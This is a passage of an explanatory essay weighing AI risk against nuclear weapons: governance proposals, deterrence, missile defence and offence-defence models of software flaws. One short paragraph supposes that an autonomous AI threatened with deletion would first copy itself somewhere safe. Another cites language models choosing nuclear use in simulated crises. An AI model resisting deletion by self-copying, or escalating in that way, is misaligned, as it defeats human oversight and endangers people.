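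If Gates's claim is about scale, it is wrong on his own figures, because a billion deaths would be far fewer than the 5.3 billion people without food in the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled. The claim is more plausible if it is about likelihood. Nine governments control the warheads, and each would put its own country at risk by using them, whereas nobody knows how many small groups would release a plague if they could. But designing a pathogen is only one of the steps to a catastrophe, and experiments on how much AI helps with the others would be better evidence than Gates's confidence. He has also been inconsistent about when AI became useful to bioterrorists. In mid-September he told NPR that it was crossing that threshold "right now", but *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month he was saying it had done so early in the year.

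Gates wants safeguards and monitoring in every AI model. He acknowledges that anyone can take an open model and switch the monitoring off, so he would let such models stay free and adaptable but require people to run them on platforms where governments can check the safeguards. This would change what an open-weight model is, since people download one to run it wherever they like. The rule could bind companies that rent out computing power, which would help because few people own the hardware for the largest models. It would not stop someone who owned that hardware or rented it in a country without the rule.

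### How long a closed model stays ahead

Keeping the weights of the best models secret stops a dangerous ability from spreading only until somebody publishes another model that has it. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. A generation in AI lasts months, whereas the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and ended when just one other country built it.

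Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a novice through something dangerous and decides not to release it. If open-weight models are six months behind at that kind of task, anyone will be able to download the same ability about six months later, unless the publishers of those models also hold back. The company will have a better model by then, but an attacker only needs one that is good enough for the job.

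The delay therefore helps only if people use it, for example by giving defenders early access to the closed model so that they can repair software before attackers get an equivalent. A six-month lag is plenty for a repair that takes two weeks but almost useless for one that takes five years. Containment depends on the lag in the dangerous task, and an average across tasks can mislead because open models may be close behind in writing software but much further behind in attacking it.

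### An atomic agency for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have both suggested an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Gates called for a global body too, arguing in an essay that countries with their own regulators would still face risks from across their borders (Washington Examiner, *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy. It also inspects power stations and research reactors in countries without nuclear weapons, to check that nobody is moving material into a weapons programme.

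Afina and Lewis object that this would not work for AI, because software is intangible and leaves nothing like the traces that inspectors find in a nuclear plant. Open models make the problem worse, since there may be no single place to inspect. Afina and Lewis prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would let companies release AI products in stages after audits and risk assessments. They also want an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would gather evidence for governments to act on.

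Some researchers propose that inspectors count hardware instead. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, studied nuclear verification and argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checks that have already succeeded, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, also in her review, base a similar argument on the supply chain, because few companies can make advanced chips. Manufacturers would record who bought their chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to see whether the numbers matched. The largest data centres would be hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

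This answers part of the objection. By counting chips, inspectors could find out who was able to train a leading model and notice if thousands of chips went missing. A count would not show what the chips were doing, since a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a medical model or a model for cyberattacks. To find out, inspectors would need the operators' records, which companies and armies would be reluctant to show. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A chip count could help to control the next generation of models, but it could not undo the spread of a model that people had already downloaded.

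The IAEA mainly watches countries that do not have the bomb. An AI agency on the same pattern would watch everyone except the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, so it would miss most of the training that could be dangerous. Both countries would have to accept inspection themselves. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from additional countries. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers see restraint as in their own interest.

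There were small signs of progress in September 2026. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms urging them to slow down alongside American companies. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026), he said that none had replied. The two governments achieved more. After President Xi met President Trump in Washington later that week, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel is more like the rules for ships at sea than an inspectorate. It may help the two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it does not restrict who can obtain AI.

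### What restriction costs defenders

Restricting access to AI also keeps it from people who would use it well. Gates complained to Klein that Anthropic had made the filters on its Mythos and Fable models too strict, so that people who ask about cancer end up with one of the company's smaller models. He told NPR that hundreds of thousands of farmers in Asia and Africa already use AI tools, which can identify a crop disease from a photograph or advise on fertiliser. Controls on uranium do no comparable harm, because hardly anyone is worse off for being unable to buy bomb-grade uranium.

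People who think AI is worse than nuclear weapons point out that criminals can download it, while people who think AI also supplies the defence point out that hospitals can too. Both are right about access. But equal access does not guarantee that the two are evenly matched, because a criminal needs to find only one flaw that a hospital has not yet repaired.

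## Deterrence and missile defence: what has protected people from nuclear weapons

The main protection people have had from nuclear weapons since August 1945 is that the governments able to launch them have decided not to. A city can do almost nothing about an incoming warhead, whereas a hospital can repair a flaw in its computer systems before a criminal finds it.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie anticipated this in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), when only the United States had the bomb. He wrote that armed forces had so far existed chiefly to win wars and would now have to exist to avert them. He doubted that any defence could stop enough bombs to save a city. But a government that expected to lose its own cities in return would gain nothing by attacking, so he thought a country's first task was to make sure it could retaliate.

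A state has a second strike if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. States keep warheads in buried silos, on mobile trucks and on submarines so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. A state does not need as many warheads as its opponent to have a second strike. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against the American 3,700.

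Fear of retaliation doesn't explain every case of restraint. The United States lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a norm, arguing that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent and expected other countries to condemn anyone who used them. The norm may be weaker among the public. When Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a majority approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would save 20,000 American soldiers.

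### Safety or luck

Deterrence depends on leaders knowing whether they are under attack, and several times they have nearly been wrong. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning computers, and screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

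On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, and he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

The most disputed case came during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain thought that war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, calmed him down. Other accounts are less dramatic, and historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

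Optimists point out that in each case somebody checked or hesitated, and no weapon went off. Sagan was less reassured after studying accidents in the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that safety devices could cause false alarms, and that organisations tended to explain away their mistakes instead of learning from them.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle the dispute. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through those 81 years without one. At 0.1% a year the chance would have been 92%, and at 4% it would have been less than 4%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk as high as 4% a year, but it is little help in telling 1% from 0.1%. The difference matters because a risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of war within a century. Deterrence probably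 made leaders reluctant to fight, but it did much less to protect them from faulty equipment. The outcome of the 1983 false alarm depended partly on which officer was on duty.

### Why shields have not replaced deterrence

The alternative to deterrence is to shoot the warheads down. Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. If the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so four warheads get through on average. The chance that none gets through is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. That chance rises to 45% with three interceptors per warhead and 85% with four, but four per warhead requires 400 interceptors.

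Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* rejects this as evidence that a shield against long-range missiles would work. Stopping 96% of ordinary rockets would be a great success, since a rocket that gets through may destroy a house, but the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the possible toll from one nuclear warhead over a large American city at a million people.

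The example also favours the defender, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. As the Society's study group explains, extra interceptors do not help if they all share a design flaw, or if none of them can distinguish the warhead from the objects around it. If the 20% of misses all came from warheads disguised well enough to fool every interceptor, 20 of the 100 would get through however many interceptors the defender fired.

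Warheads are easy to disguise in space. A missile from North Korea would release its warhead above the atmosphere, where the warhead would coast for 20 to 30 minutes. There is no air there to slow a light balloon of metal-coated plastic, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the defender sees only balloons. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect the mainland against long-range missiles. Firing two at each object, it could engage 22 objects, so two missiles, each releasing a warhead and ten convincing decoys, would use up the stock. An attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to blind the radars. The study group expected American defences to remain weak for the next 15 years, even against North Korea.

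A defender can avoid the decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptors have to be close by, and a defender that cannot station them near the launch site has to put them in orbit. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so most are out of range at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched together would take about 1,600 orbiting interceptors if the system fired almost automatically. Stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles, which burn out sooner, would take 16,000, or 36,000 if somebody had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

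The attacker can add another missile for about $20 million, and matching it would cost the defender roughly 1,000 times as much. This ratio is based on old prices for satellites and launches, and commercial launches have become far cheaper since. But even if the ratio is ten times too high, the defender would pay about 100 times as much as the attacker.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national shield, later named Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any country. He put its cost at $175 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That estimate was for one illustrative design, not a specific proposal from the administration (Associated Press, 2026).

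The Budget Office's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage ten missiles at once. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the interceptors account for $743 billion of the $1.2 trillion total, partly because each satellite lasts only about five years, so the United States would need around 30,000 over 20 years. The estimate already assumes cheaper launches than today's, and launches make up less than 5% of the orbiting layer's cost, so even cheaper rockets would save little. Russia or China could still overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

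The Pentagon has described a much smaller first stage. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that this stage would mostly connect existing systems to deter an attack on American leaders or a limited strike by a rogue state, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. A second stage, with technology that is not ready yet, is due in 2035, and Guetlein expects to spend about $185 billion by then. In November, senators on the appropriations committee cut the request for the coming year from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports.

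The orbiting interceptors are still at the prototype stage. The Space Force gave contracts to 12 companies in April 2026. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the contest after a first evaluation, according to Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest*, which cites Bloomberg. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* puts American spending on missile defence at more than $500 billion over seven decades, and argues that no system has yet proved able to stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

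### How a shield can raise the danger

A shield that would fail against a full attack may still work against a weakened one, which alarms rivals. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its enemy has the 96% shield from the example above. If the country launched all 300, about 12 would get through. If the enemy struck first and destroyed 90% of them, only 30 would be left for retaliation. On average about one of those would get through, and there would be a 29% chance that none did. The shield would therefore be much more useful to the enemy if it struck first than if it waited to be attacked.

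The rival has reason to respond if it worries that its threat to retaliate has become less convincing, even if it does not believe anyone is planning a first strike. Before the shield existed, it could land 30 warheads after such a strike. To land the same number now, it would need 750 warheads to survive. It could build more missiles, add decoys, or design weapons that fly round the shield. It could also prepare to launch as soon as it received a satellite warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm like Petrov's more dangerous. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to arm.

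The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines strategic stability as a relationship in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A missile defence can create both incentives long before it protects anyone. The American Physical Society points out that a defence protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but it affects the arms race immediately.

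The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this reasoning in 1972. Five years earlier, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences could provoke an arms race, and Kosygin had rejected the argument. According to EBSCO, some Americans also feared that the Soviet Union might attack before the American system, Safeguard, was ready, while others feared that the United States would feel safe enough to attack once it was.

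President Nixon and Soviet General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences, on 26 May 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, one to defend the capital and one to defend a missile field, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but closed the site within months of completing it.

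The choice of a missile field shows that not every missile defence threatens a rival's second strike. Interceptors around cities weaken the threat of a rival's retaliation, but those around silos help their owner to retaliate. *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* (Lang, 2017) lists protecting America's land-based retaliatory forces first among Safeguard's tasks.

In the treaty's preamble, both governments called limits on defences a "substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The results were mixed. Both sides kept adding warheads to their missiles through the 1970s, and deep cuts came only as the Cold War ended. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, and both arsenals kept shrinking for years afterwards. Then in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*, President Putin announced new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences,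 including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. China has built hundreds of new silos, and in May 2025 it joined Russia in accusing the United States of using Golden Dome to seek "overwhelming military superiority", according to CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*.

Supporters of Golden Dome doubt that American restraint would have prevented any of this. Marc Berkowitz, a Pentagon space policy official, told senators that stability could not depend on leaving American society open to retaliation. The Washington Times (2026) also reported his view that Russia and China object to the shield because it would make their threats less effective. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* finds no sign that the two countries seek a balance. Supporters may be right about motives, since both governments have other reasons to arm and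 both benefit from blaming Washington. But a rival that wants an advantage has as much reason to build weapons that can overcome a shield as one that only wants to be safe.

### Whether threats can restrain AI

Deterrence works only against an opponent who is known, has something to lose and controls whether the attack happens. Governments competing to build advanced AI come closest to meeting these conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence for them called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

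Their argument starts with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The state has a reason to sabotage the project because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone may suffer if it doesn't. It would begin with spying and covert hacking to spoil the model's training, move to open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since every government can expect this response, none should try to race ahead alone. The three authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out the escalation steps in advance and build data centres far from cities.

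Critics doubt that the parallel holds. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that the plan relies on preventive attacks, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation. A government can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it would have to sabotage an AI project while the danger was still a forecast. It might also be attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has pointed out that it is hard to see what a rival is doing. Counting chips and buildings can miss an advance in software, so a state might strike too late, or strike a harmless project. A developer that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its work and keep copies of its models elsewhere.

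By contrast, Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If such threats worked, they would deter the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on.

Threats are of little use against an attacker whom nobody can identify. Satellites can detect a ballistic missile's launch and show where it came from. But someone using a downloaded model to attack a power company can work through hijacked computers in several countries, and the first victims of an engineered disease may fall ill far from where it was released. Retaliating against the wrong state could start a war. Governments can still deter companies that operate under their own names. OpenAI, for instance, has customers, money and legal permission to operate, and could lose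 all of them over what its agents do.

An AI system acting without an operator has no cities or citizens to protect. A threat to delete it would matter only if deletion interfered with its goals, but then it would also have a reason to copy itself somewhere safe first, which no opponent in nuclear deterrence has been able to do.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth describes the game of chicken, which the economist Thomas Schelling used to explain nuclear crises. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, so each tries to convince the other that he will keep going. Schelling saw that a government can apply this pressure without deciding to start a war, by raising the risk that one begins through accident or miscalculation. Kluth thinks that AI companies, and the United States and China, are running the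 same sort of risk. He adds that AI systems may become players themselves, without the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

The game shows the pressure to keep going, but it makes swerving look safer than it may be. A driver who swerves survives, but a developer that slows down may not if its competitor carries on and loses control. Both drivers can also see that a crash is possible, whereas a leader who expects AI to bring only victory has no reason to swerve. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." These differences strengthen Kluth's case for slowing down together, with each side checking on the other. Stafford and colleagues, also cited in Hatz's review, modelled such races and found them particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. In their model, spending on safety could even increase the risk, because it encouraged developers to release less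 mature systems sooner.

### How AI affects nuclear deterrence

AI could also weaken or strengthen existing deterrence between nuclear states. Much of the public worry is about machines launching the weapons. In a King's College London study, language models playing leaders in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to give a machine the power to launch them. An American law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, though this is limited evidence because an army would be unlikely to advertise its most secret project. Still, leaders rarely give away this kind of power, and AI can endanger deterrence without having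 control of the weapons.

One danger is that AI will help find the weapons that a second strike depends on. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and computing were already making nuclear forces harder to hide. Software can search satellite pictures for mobile launchers much faster than people can, and it can pick out faint patterns in recordings from underwater microphones.

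Submarines remain difficult targets because seawater blocks light and radar and bends sound. An attacker would also have to find nearly all of them at once. Suppose a state has five submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 59% chance of destroying all five. According to War on the Rocks, a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, so one survivor would be enough for a devastating reply. The same arithmetic that defeats missile shields protects submarines, but in both cases it assumes that the chances are independent. A new method of detection could expose all five submarines together.

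Launchers on land are easier to find than submarines. In the 2026 war between Iran and the United States, American drones waited overhead to destroy hidden missiles and drones when they appeared, but Iran kept firing. The hunt was good enough to wear down an enemy over months, but a nuclear first strike would have to succeed within minutes. Better tracking combined with a missile shield would be more worrying than either alone, because the shield would only have to stop the few weapons that the search had missed. A government that feared this combination might put its forces on higher alert even if its submarines were still safe.

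AI may also leave leaders with less time. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and decide what to do, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. This probably overstates the change for countries with good satellites, because these weapons are launched on rockets, and infrared satellites can spot a large rocket within about a minute of launch. The loss of time is more serious for countries that rely on ground radar. In the time that remains, fake images and mistaken analysis could persuade leaders that an enemy was preparing to strike.

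Better warning is the most hopeful possibility. Software that compared data from many sensors might have recognised that the 1983 alarm came from sunlight on clouds, or noticed in 1979 that the screens showed missiles no radar had detected. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on which to train such a system, and an enemy might find ways to deceive it. A long record of accuracy could also make a false alarm much harder to dismiss. Petrov doubted his computers partly because they were new, whereas an officer whose system had been right for twenty years might trust it.

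## When more capability on both sides helps the defender

In the earlier example of a missile shield, four of the 100 warheads got through on average. If both sides doubled their forces, eight would get through. AI can supply the defence only if there are contests in which fewer attacks succeed as both sides become more capable. Such contests exist, but the attacker usually gains first, and the defender gains later only if it can act on what it finds.

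### Measuring the balance

In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state has to spend $3 million to conquer a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender.

A single ratio like this can mislead. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that it seems to imply that the size of the budgets doesn't matter. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million, then $6 million should be just enough to overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoided this by tying the ratio to what the defender has deployed, but they did not highlight that the balance can therefore change as the defender spends more. Their ratio also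 allows only for victory or defeat, which suits the conquest of a country better than a cyberattack that shuts down some of its power stations.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead with a function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Success might mean square kilometres captured or missiles that hit, and the investments might be in money, troops or hours of work. For any chosen level of success, S*, the balance is

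D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The ratio is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker the chosen level of success. A larger number means an easier attack, which is the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio.

Missile defence shows how this number can change. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and the attacker wants one missile on average to get through. Against 5 interceptors it needs 5 missiles, a ratio of one interceptor per missile. Against 50 it needs 25, and the ratio is 2. Against 375 it needs 125, and the ratio is 3. The attacker needs fewer missiles per interceptor as both sides build more, even though each interceptor's chance of hitting stays the same.

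One can also use the function to work out whether the attacker does better or worse as both budgets grow while their ratio stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call either kind of change "scaling". Neither measure includes the damage that a successful attack does, so a contest that favours the defender ten to one may still be intolerable if one successful attack destroys a city.

### Gaps first, coverage later

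Garfinkel and Dafoe expect many contests to follow a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their models, with numbers chosen for illustration, describes an invasion across a border with ten possible crossing points. One unit of troops is the most that can usefully fight at any one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker loses two units for every unit it overcomes, so it needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to get anyone through.

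When each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one place, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. The attacker loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. When each side has two or three units, the attacker strikes in two or three places and gets 1.2 units through in total. With four units each, the total falls to 0.8. With five, it falls to zero, because the defender has half a unit in every place, which is enough to stop the one unit that the attacker can fit there.

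So more resources on both sides help the attacker while there are gaps to exploit, but help the defender once it can cover the whole front. In 1940 German forces invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources. They make a similar argument about Normandy in 1944, where the Allies misled the Germans about the landing sites so that they spread their forces thinly. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have held every likely beach. These claims about the two campaigns can't be tested, but a much more detailed model of ground war, by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, produced the same pattern.

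According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, four conditions are together enough for more capability on both sides to end up helping the defender. First, a defender that fully covers one way in must be able to stop attacks there. Second, with enough investment, it must be able to cover every way in. Third, at some lower level of investment, its coverage must have gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it is stopped at every way in, but achieve something if it gets through any of them.

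Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If P is the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it, the average number of hits on the ship is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the number of interceptors per missile, D/A, stays the same, twice as many missiles produce twice as many hits. To avoid this, the defender would have to fill the air with interceptors until no path to the ship remained open. But interceptors fired that densely would get in each other's way or collide, and a ship can carry only so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think that more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

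Defensive drones might do better than interceptors, because they can hover in one area, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might close off the airspace around a ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main model deals with zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that an attacker has found but the program's developers and users do not know about. The attacker and defender both search for flaws, and a flaw that both find is no use to the attacker because the defender repairs it.

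In a simplified example with invented numbers, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find each flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw that it finds (probability p) and the defender misses (probability 1 − p), so on average 100p(1 − p) flaws are open to attack. As both sides improve, this number rises from 9 at p = 0.1 to 25 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 9 at p = 0.9. The two sides mostly find different flaws when their tools are poor, but a defender with excellent tools finds most of the flaws that the attacker finds.

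In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defenders gain little by searching. In the example, his argument holds for poor tools but not for good ones. At p = 0.1 the attacker finds an average of ten flaws, and the defender's search removes one of them. At p = 0.9 the attacker finds an average of 90, and the defender's search removes 81 of them.

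So far the defender has repaired every flaw it found. In practice, somebody has to write a patch, and the people who run the software have to install it. If they do so in time for only a share q of the flaws the defender finds, the average number of open flaws is 100p(1 − pq).

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Open flaws if defenders patch all they find (q = 1) | If they patch 80% (q = 0.8) | If they patch half (q = 0.5) |
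|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 30.8 | 45.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

At q = 0.5, the number of open flaws keeps rising until it reaches 50 at p = 1. The slope of the formula is 100(1 − 2pq), so the number of open flaws peaks at p = 1/(2q). That peak comes at p = 0.5 with complete patching and at p = 0.625 with 80% patching. If q is 0.5 or less, there is no peak before p reaches 1, so better search tools cannot help the defender on balance, however good they become, unless people also patch faster.

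Even past the turning point, the defender may be worse off than it was at the start. If it patches 80% of the flaws it finds, perfect search tools leave 20 flaws open, more than twice as many as at p = 0.1. With perfect tools, the defender would have to patch about 91% of the flaws it finds to be no worse off than at p = 0.1.

A fall in the average number of open flaws can also give a false sense of progress. If one flaw is enough to take over the system, having 9 open is hardly better than having 25. At p = 0.9, even with complete patching, the chance that the attacker finds no open flaw is less than 1 in 10,000. At p = 0.99, it is only 37%. A defender that cannot tolerate a single break-in needs either nearly perfect tools or a way to limit what an intruder can do once inside.

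Real searches are also less independent than this. If both sides use the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that this overlap favours the defender. With complete overlap, 100p(1 − q) flaws would be open, which is zero if the defender patches every flaw it finds. If it leaves some unpatched, the number still grows as the tools improve. Programmers also introduce new flaws as they write code, so the defender has to find flaws faster than they appear. If tools ever let defenders do that and find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage.

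The side that gets a better tool first has a large advantage. Suppose the defender patches every flaw it finds. If it has a 0.9 chance of finding each flaw and the attacker has a 0.5 chance, only 5 flaws in 100 are open to attack. If the chances are reversed, 45 are. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. With faster-than-exponential growth, LeCun's argument that good people will have the better AI would be much stronger if those people started with the lead, but would fail if they did not.

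None of this shows how far along the curve real software is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. Counting the flaws an AI tool has found can't settle the question, because nobody knows how many it missed. A tool that finds 1,000 flaws may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

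### Holes and forgeries

Not every contest is a search for repairable flaws. The economist Tom Cunningham sketches four types of contest in notes he calls "enormously loose" by the standards of economic theory.

If defenders can fix the weaknesses they find, better searching by both sides eventually favours the defenders, because the weaknesses run out. The owner of a server, for example, can repair each flaw. Better searching favours the attacker when defenders can only watch the weak points, because the same number of guards must then watch more of them. Bodyguards can watch the windows and rooftops around a speaker but cannot block them off, and Cunningham guesses that AI will help assassins who use drones more than the people trying to stop them.

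Whether better tests help the defender against forgery depends on what he is checking. A buyer at a wool auction can test the wool itself, so better tests make it harder to sell him bad wool. But someone who examines an old letter is looking for signs of who wrote it, which is a fact outside the letter. Better tests can help the forger here, because he can run them on his own work and revise it until it passes. If both sides had a perfect detector, he could make a letter that no examiner could tell from a real one. Cunningham puts targeted email fraud and faked research data among the contests that favour the attacker, for much the same reason.

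His result for watching depends on attention staying scarce while searching gets easier. That may be true of bodyguards, but AI could do some of the watching. A program can monitor every connection to a hospital's network at once, which no team of people could do. If watching improves as fast as searching, the contest becomes more like the border with ten crossings, where enough troops can cover every gap.

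A defender may also be able to move from a contest it is losing to one it can win. AI can imitate a customer's voice, so a bank clerk who relies on the voice can be fooled. If the clerk hangs up and rings the number the bank has on file, even a perfect imitation is not enough. A defender can also be forced into a harder contest. When a manufacturer stops issuing updates for a hospital scanner, the hospital can no longer fix its security flaws and has to watch for attacks that exploit them.

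### Whether new technology has moved the balance before

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, has argued that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. He points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. His broadest evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate fluctuates but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that favours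 attack may leave the balance of power much as it was.

In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance is between two particular opponents, whereas the death rate adds up every war in the world. The theory also does not predict a simple link between the balance and the number of deaths. When attack is easy, wars should be more common, but when defence is easy, they may be longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%.

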